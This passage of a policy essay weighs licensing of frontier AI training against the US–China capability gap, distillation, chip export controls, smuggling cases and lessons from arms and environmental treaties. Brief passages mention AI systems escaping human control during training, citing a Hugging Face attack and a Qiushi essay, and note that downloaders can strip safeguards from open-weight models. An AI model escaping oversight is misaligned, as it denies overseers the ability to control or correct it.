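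### How large is the American lead?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

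These groups disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI saw it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months, as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and found American models harder to copy.

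Reports disagree about the size of the American lead. Stanford's AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the test Bloomberg used, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But Artificial Analysis gave the best American model 65 points in November and the best Chinese one 47. A percentage doesn't show how long the follower will take to catch up, which is what matters for licensing.

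Even a single index can give two estimates of how far one group of models lags another. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, with a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year on that index, so 8 points would represent about seven months of progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, explains that such estimates differ because developers release models in steps. The estimated lag depends on whether you compare the follower with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

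A seven-month lead would survive a six-week licensing decision. If each new generation of models waited three months for a licence and the rival's models did not have to wait, simple subtraction suggests the lead would disappear during the third generation. The lead would last longer on Gan's assumptions, because the rival would have less and less to learn from the leader.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt must cover every country, because they think superintelligence built with current methods would be disastrous whoever built it. In the simple model, they would set r and u about equally high, and a licence that didn't make training much safer would achieve very little.

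IFP focuses more on using the lead to build defences. It estimates that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months, so an eight-month lead would mean roughly three times the ability. In August, IFP predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model like Mythos widely by the end of the year. That left the United States about four months to strengthen its computer security. IFP also recommends extending the lead, partly to give the government more time to manage the risks.

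### How much do followers learn from the leader?

In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to make up for a shortage of computing power. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), called for protecting as large an American lead as possible. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such protection, but others share its concern. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites one unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

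The recent crackdown on distillation is a rough test of who is right about its importance. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and American laboratories now hide more of their models' reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these measures. If Chinese progress slows sharply, distillation was probably important. But Chinese companies lost access to many rented chips at about the same time, and the developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed models for that reason, so the two causes will be hard to separate.

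Licensing that slows the leader holds back a follower only if the follower still depends on the leader. In Gan's main scenario, learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. That figure follows from assumptions about the size of the lead and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5.

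A licensing law could therefore make up for some of the delay it causes by requiring developers to guard against distillation and theft. It would have to avoid keeping safety research secret, because a rival that learns to train more safely reduces the danger to everyone.

### Would companies or training runs move abroad?

No country has required a training licence, so nobody has seen how companies would respond to one, and their threats to leave are a poor guide to what they would do. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

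Moving a frontier laboratory would be difficult because it would need billions of dollars' worth of chips and a very large power supply at the new site, and many of its staff might refuse to go. New companies and individual researchers could choose their location much more freely. A country with a strict licence might therefore lose future developers before it drove out existing ones.

A company can move its training runs abroad without moving itself. Chinese developers have long rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia because American export rules limit what they can buy at home. An American company that had been refused a licence could try the same thing to avoid the licensing law. A legislature could prevent this by applying the law to every run an American company carries out, wherever the chips are. To escape the law, the company would then have to move its legal home and perhaps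 its staff, and it might still need a licence to sell its model in the United States.

A country can also lose business without any company leaving. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that without an international agreement, regulation could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. In the simple model, this disadvantage would reduce q gradually, as customers and investors moved their money to companies that could release better models sooner.

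### What happens when foreign models arrive as downloads?

American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models. The coding company Cursor built a specialised model on top of one, which made Cursor's model much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to lead a popular ranking of coding ability. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took this as evidence that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

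Anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A government could forbid companies to use foreign models it hadn't approved, and large companies would probably obey. But it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded, and criminals would have little reason to delete theirs.

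A licence can delay misuse of a new ability, but not for long if foreign developers publish models with the same ability a few months later. IFP makes a similar point about restrictions on American models that have already been trained. Licensing before training has one advantage over such restrictions, because nobody can distil or steal a model that a company never built. Foreign developers would have to reach the ability through their own research, which might take longer.

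The availability of foreign models for download is a weaker objection to rules about accidents inside laboratories. A Chinese open-weight model doesn't make it any safer for an American company to train a more capable one without proper monitoring. If the main fear is that an AI system will escape during training, as in the Hugging Face attack, a licence could reduce that danger at home even if people could download a model with last year's abilities for free.

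### Would China stay outside?

China wants to lead in AI. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling senior officials in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative". A country that is behind also has reason to distrust limits that would keep it there. Yet China's recent statements suggest its leaders are taking the dangers more seriously.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Those standards would presumably cover training. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this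 the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

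None of this commits China to licensing training, or even to discussing it. But China could probably introduce a licence faster than the United States could. Its government already checks chatbots before the public can use them, and it doesn't need to win over a divided legislature. It might be willing to introduce one if it thought American developers would face similar limits. China would find it harder to stop publishing so many of its best models, because Chinese companies have used open weights to win customers around the world.

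### Could the United States be the outsider?

It is at least as plausible that China would adopt licensing and the United States would refuse as the reverse, which American critics usually assume. No American bill that would limit training is close to becoming law. The September safety accord between Trump and six AI companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still has as much to gain from going faster.

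If China or the EU licensed training and the United States did not, the licence would reduce global risk much less. Suppose Chinese developers have a 10% chance of arriving first, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if they do and 20% if American developers do. If a Chinese licence cut the Chinese figures to 5% and 8%, total risk would fall only from 19.5% to 19.4%, assuming that only the first arrival matters. China would bear the cost of licensing and still face almost the same total risk, nearly all of it from American developers.

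Total risk would fall further if both countries slowed down equally and China's licence also made its developers safer. In the earlier example with an outsider's risk of 20%, an American licence alone cut total risk from 15.5% to 12.8%. If China also introduced a licence that halved its developers' risk to 10%, and the United States kept its 90% chance of arriving first because both countries slowed down equally, total risk would be 8.2%. Either change alone would achieve most of that further reduction. Total risk would be 9.2% if the United States kept its 90% chance but China's risk stayed at 20%, and 8.8% if China's risk fell to 10% but the American chance still dropped to 60%.

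## Can export controls hold back countries that stay outside?

Export controls can slow developers in a country that stays outside, but they have not stopped China from training advanced models. They will matter less as China makes more of its own chips. Chinese developers have between a seventh and a sixteenth of the computing power available in the United States, yet their best models are only about half a year behind. A country that licensed training at home could use export controls to protect its lead while its developers waited for licensing decisions.

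### What the rules cover

An export licence lets a company send a particular product to a particular buyer for a stated use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides each application and can attach conditions. It refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each sale individually under "case-by-case review". Under both policies, officials decide who may have the chips. They don't examine what the buyer plans to train, which a training licence would require them to do.

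BIS identifies advanced chips mainly by a score:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its performance score is 4,800 or more. The H100 scores about 15,800, based on its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay below the threshold. The rules also compare a chip's score with its area, so that a company can't avoid them by dividing one large processor into several small ones.

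The controls also cover the machines that make chips. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have tightened rules on selling these machines to China. The Dutch company ASML can't sell China its most advanced printing machines, so Chinese factories use older ones that make less dense chips at higher cost.

American law can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. TSMC uses American machines and software, so under the "foreign direct product" rule the chip can count as an American export. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes one case in which the rule required factories to get a licence from BIS before supplying 13 listed Chinese companies. If TSMC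 ignored the rule, it would risk losing its own access to American equipment.

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The November rule on data centres, described earlier, now limits this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must count linked data centres together, so splitting the chips among several buildings doesn't get around the rule. If a data centre won't disclose its customers, the law presumes the exporter knew about any Chinese users. But the rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

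### Four years of changing policy

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China chips with slower connections |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more foreign-made tools |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide |
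| April to July 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, then allowed sales again |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | Formally withdrew the diffusion rule and restricted overseas rental |

President Biden's administration issued the diffusion rule a week before he left office. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving chips and models to countries and companies that accepted certain security measures, while keeping them from others. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it until November 2026.

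The decision to sell H200s to China came with unusual conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It barred a seller from sending China more than half as many chips of a given type as it sold for use in the United States, and it required independent testers in the United States to check the chips before export. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that President Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips meant for foreign customers. Because Taiwanese-made chips had to pass through the United States for testing, the government would collect a share of each sale.

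Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 sales to China. American policy was only part of the reason. The Chinese government had also in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers.

Congress now wants to make the limits harder for a president to relax. On 3 December, the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, though Lau and colleagues describe a revised version as a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require the location checks discussed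 earlier. The Match Act would compel allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, according to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). American officials would first negotiate with those allies and then apply the controls to their companies anyway. The Dutch have a lot to lose, because China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year.

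### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of China's AI computing power vary with what researchers count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP puts China's supply this year at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including rented chips, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. IFP gives the United States a 16-fold advantage.

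Rented and smuggled chips supply much of China's computing power. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that nearly a quarter of that power comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggling. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at about a fifth of the total, but a third of what developers could use for frontier training, because rented chips are in larger clusters.

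Export controls seem to slow Chinese models much less than they reduce Chinese computing power. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so if nothing else mattered, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be about 21 months behind, and one with a seventh would be about 15 months behind. IFP puts the actual lag at 6.5 months. Distillation, published research and efficient engineering could account for the difference, and none of these needs an export licence. The comparison is rough because a country's total computing power isn't the same as the compute in its largest run.

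The shortage still hurts Chinese companies. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it. Tencent's president said training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Hindustan Times expects smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, since they have no other business to pay for delays and need new models to attract investors.

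In ChinaTalk's forecast, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the November rule removes would delay when Chinese developers reach a given level of frontier compute by a little over a month, as of the end of 2028. Enforcement would therefore have to stop a little under 60% of rentals to produce the six-month delay in the article's title. That should be possible in principle, because three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. The main obstacle may be the exemption for recommendation systems. The largest customer of the company that runs two of those sites is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok, so officials would have to check whether ByteDance was using the chips to rank videos or to train models.

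### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's total computing power at the time.

The researchers made the estimate in two ways. They added up chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, they estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly close for such a secretive trade, but both rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Known allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were true, the total would be about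 375,000 if investigators had detected 80% of the trade, and 1.2 million if they had detected 25%.

The largest alleged smuggling scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro, containing about 80,000 chips. Trade figures also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

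Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, shows how hard it is to establish what happened even when investigators know whom to investigate. C4ADS (2026), which studies illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed was South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. In one cluster, they could have matched the training compute of Grok 4 in a little over four months.

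That doesn't prove the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US statement confirming a criminal investigation announced no charges against it, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports. According to the same statement, 17 people have been charged in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

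The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officers in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, Megaspeed now needs American permission to buy advanced chips. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the department handed the case to prosecutors after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department's agents. The department says it followed proper procedure. Two years may be a normal length for a criminal investigation, but a smuggler could finish several frontier training runs in that time.

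### Do controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of controls argue that China can't soon replace what it is losing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output has the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The H200s that the Commerce Department approved by May would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output this year.

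The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled memory from South Korea. If it had to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling ten times as much memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

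The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Older chips remain useful. As of December 2025, chips of the H100 and H200 generation powered 18 of the 20 largest publicly known clusters, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

Critics reply that a company with no foreign rival has a guaranteed market and a strong reason to improve. Huawei took a fifth of China's AI processor market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them. Huawei expects to offer its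 next training chip early in 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

But market share is a misleading measure of self-sufficiency. Suppose China gets 400,000 chips from its own factories and 600,000 from abroad. If imports fall to 45,000, the domestic share rises from 40% to about 90%, even though domestic production has not grown and the country gets less than half as many chips as before. Supporters and critics of controls would both expect the share to rise, so a rise is not evidence for either side.

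| What to watch | If controls mainly buy time | If they mainly speed up self-sufficiency | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of computing power | Stays below about 5% of Nvidia's through 2028 | Rises well above 5% | Under 4% |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Remains scarce and often faulty | Most of it becomes usable within two years | About a fifth of the newest type is usable |
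| Frontier training on Chinese chips | Remains rare | Becomes routine | Just beginning |
| Gap between the best models | Grows beyond nine months and stays there | Grows briefly, then shrinks | Four to nine months |

Analysts also disagree about how much Chinese factories can produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year if it made nothing else. That may be consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, because a die needs enough fast memory to make a good AI chip. If Chinese companies solve the memory problem sooner than Epoch AI expects, Huawei's output could grow quickly, though Epoch AI thinks its chips would still trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

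The Institute for Progress argues that China would favour its own chipmakers even without American export controls, so selling American chips there would do little to hold those chipmakers back. China's reluctance to accept H20s and H200s supports this for the present. It is weaker evidence about 2022, when Chinese companies still bought most of their best chips from Nvidia and had less reason to trust Huawei's. The controls may have started a drive for self-sufficiency that will now continue whether or not the United States relaxes them.

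On current evidence, controls on chipmaking machines probably delay China for longer than controls on chips alone. Chinese companies that can't buy foreign chips turn to Chinese factories, and controls on machines limit what those factories can make. The delay would be most useful to a licensing country before about 2030, after which Chinese companies may be able to build more of the machines themselves.

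### What CoCom and encryption controls achieved

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, who agreed on common lists of controlled goods and could each block exceptions. No treaty bound them, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

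Soviet engineers copied IBM computers but fell steadily further behind. CoCom contributed to that, though central planning would have held back the Soviet computer industry anyway. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled equipment for shaping submarine propellers, which American officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines. The allies often disagreed about what to restrict, since an American ban could cost European exporters more than American ones. CoCom lasted until 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not let members block one another's sales.

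American controls on encryption failed much sooner. In the early 1990s, the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using idle time on his institution's computers.

People abroad could get stronger encryption than American export controls allowed. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government largely gave up the controls in 2000, but some websites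 kept supporting the weak versions made for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

AI chips resemble the goods that CoCom controlled. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and a buyer who smuggles one can't copy it. They also become outdated, so a country under export controls has to keep finding new supplies. Leaks are likely because chips move in many small, valuable shipments, and the allies have conflicting commercial interests, as they did under CoCom. But China is much richer than the Soviet Union was, a much more capable manufacturer, and a much larger customer.

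Published model weights are more like PGP. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The recipient can then make unlimited copies. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of some very large models, but it exempted published weights. The November rule abolished that requirement. Officials could still use export law against an individual company's models, as they did with Anthropic's in June.

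Chip controls would limit some of the harm from published weights, because running a model for millions of users or as thousands of agents takes a lot of hardware. They would do little to stop a small group of criminals who need only a few copies. A licensing country could use chip controls to limit a rival's large training runs, but would have to deal with downloads of dangerous models by other means.

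### Could chips persuade a country to join?

A government could make access to chips depend on adopting similar safety laws, rather than simply denying chips to a rival. Senator Sanders proposed this in March 2026, six months before he announced his superintelligence ban. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate as S. 4214, would halt the building and upgrading of American AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. It would also place restrictions on hardware exports to countries without "comparable" laws.

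From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary would have to prohibit exports of chips, and of any product containing them, for use in AI data centres or in training or running AI models "at scale". The ban would apply to any country, and anyone in it, unless the country had three kinds of law in effect. The first would require the government to review and approve AI products before release. The second would ensure that workers shared in the economic gains from AI and robotics, partly through policies to prevent job losses. The third would require new or upgraded data centres to meet conditions on electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs.

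The bill doesn't mention training licences. A country could meet the bill's safety condition by requiring approval before release, and still let companies train any model they liked. The bill also doesn't define "comparable" or "at scale", or provide a waiver for allies. The United States doesn't have the required laws itself, so the ban could begin with no country qualifying, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, on which American chip supplies depend. Ending the moratorium on American data centres wouldn't end the export ban.

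A simpler bill could replace these conditions with a training licence and inspections. Whether another country accepted would depend partly on how easily it could do without American hardware. Let V be the value of the hardware it would otherwise buy, s the share it could replace from other sources, and C the cost of the required laws. On these terms alone, it would join if:

V(1 − s) > C

Suppose access to the hardware is worth $20 billion to a country (V) and joining would cost it $5 billion (C). A country that could replace 10% of the hardware would lose $18 billion by refusing, so it would join. One that could replace 80% would lose only $4 billion, so it would stay outside. Malaysia, which hosts data centres but doesn't make advanced AI chips, is closer to the first case. China may move towards the second as its factories improve, so an offer of chips would be worth more to it now than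 in 2030.

China currently has no such offer. S. 4214 would add a condition to American exports but leave the existing controls in place, so China could pass every law the bill describes and still be refused chips. If the AI Overwatch Act passed this month, it would block Blackwell-class sales until at least mid-2028, however China regulated AI. To use those chips as an inducement, Congress would have to provide an exception for a country that adopted and verifiably enforced a training licence. China would also have to believe the exception would last, even though within two years Washington has banned the H20, allowed it, approved the H200 and then moved towards tighter limits.

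Amodei argues that democracies need the largest lead possible so that they have room to slow down. In that view, denying chips now makes cooperation possible later. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would seem large enough. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable about slowing down, but none could say clearly how far ahead it needed to be. She thinks that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China even when measurements show that its models are behind. If she is right, the United States would keep denying chips indefinitely and never offer to cooperate.

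China has turned away older chips, so a persuasive offer might have to include newer ones, which would do the most to shorten the American lead. Letting China rent chips in other countries would be less risky than selling it chips, because a licensing government could cut off access if China broke its promises. BIS already has to decide case by case whether to license large overseas rentals to Chinese companies, and the rule doesn't list the factors it will consider. It could make a training licence one of them.

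## What do earlier treaties show about states that refuse to join?

Countries have tended to join a treaty when they would lose trade they wanted by staying out and had to give up little to join. Trade restrictions have had much less effect on governments that thought their security depended on what the treaty limited. Advanced AI offers both wealth and military power, so a country that can train frontier models would probably be harder to bring into a licensing agreement than most countries were to bring into the ozone treaty.

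| Treaty | What members did about outsiders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals, and some products containing them, with non-members | Every country joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Stopped trading the more dangerous listed chemicals with non-members | Nearly every country joined, but Israel, Egypt and North Korea did not |
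| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Sold nuclear material and equipment to non-members only under international inspection | India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it |
| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | Kept the right to exceed the limits if an outsider did | Japan stayed out, and members raised their limit on battleships |

### Why joining has to be worth it

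The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that an effective treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. A treaty can easily do one or two of these. Almost every country belonged to the 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it didn't oblige anyone to cut emissions.

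The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts from some industrialised countries. The United States refused to ratify it. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. Canada and Japan had insisted on easier terms before they would ratify, so the treaty gained members by requiring less of them. A licensing treaty could be weakened in the same way, because most governments could accept a duty to register large training runs, but far fewer would accept a duty to refuse some of them.

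Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against it. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida oranges, which mattered politically with an election approaching. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because membership was too valuable.

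A threat to cut off trade with outsiders works only if enough countries make it, because a few countries that stop trading with everyone else mostly hurt themselves. This is one reason to include a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause may sustain full cooperation, in which case nobody has to carry out the threat.

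### The Montreal Protocol: joining to keep trading

The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its minimum participation clause required at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, to join before the treaty took effect. According to UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the original group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. Members also drew up a list of products containing the chemicals and banned imports of those products from non-members.

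Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and stop subsidising those exports. They could still supply technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals. A licensing treaty could similarly restrict the sale of training chips to outsiders while sharing safety research with them.

Two other details would be useful in an AI agreement. A non-member could avoid the trade bans if it obeyed the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* records that the members considered this exemption for Colombia. A country that joined the original treaty but rejected a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals that the amendment added. Compute thresholds would need frequent revision, so an AI agreement might need a similar rule to stop members from keeping an outdated threshold and all the benefits of membership.

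The treaty also required members to study whether they could ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that they couldn't. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty. Customs officers could turn back a server, but they could hardly recognise a drug or an engine designed with an unlicensed model.

Membership became universal in 2009. The trade bans probably helped, but developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the bans and the money arrived at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. People who negotiate environmental treaties still regard the bans as a model. For example, *Non Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* suggests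 that a plastics treaty should consider banning all imports of plastics from non-members.

Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs that kept refrigerators just as cold, and American officials calculated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. But a country that gives up training frontier AI has no substitute that would make it equally rich or secure, and it may expect a rival to gain from its restraint.

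### The Chemical Weapons Convention: stricter rules for less useful chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons outright and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, partly according to how much industry uses them.

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use | Forbidden from the start |
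| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Forbidden since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, which factories use in large quantities to make plastics | Exports need a certificate from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use them |

The rules are therefore weakest where a ban would cost members the most business. By that logic, chips for AI training would belong on the third list because they have enormous civilian value, even though they are also what an outside state would most need.

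The restrictions did influence the United States. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and they lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect. An AI agreement might create similar pressure in a non-member state whose developers were losing customers in member countries. Chinese companies that sell AI services abroad would have a reason to lobby for membership, while those that mainly serve the Chinese government would not.

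Trade restrictions have not persuaded the remaining outsiders to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel signed it but has not ratified it. Egypt refuses to join as long as Israel stays out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Syria stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined within weeks and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force got inspectors into the country and led to the removal of most of the declared stockpile, which was a real gain, but Syria did not fully comply with the treaty. International investigators concluded that the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017.

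Most major powers could give up chemical weapons fairly easily because they had more effective weapons and because gas is hard to control on a battlefield. They could also ban sarin without closing their chemical industries. Harmful and useful AI can't be separated as cleanly, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help to repair a bank's computers or to attack them.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

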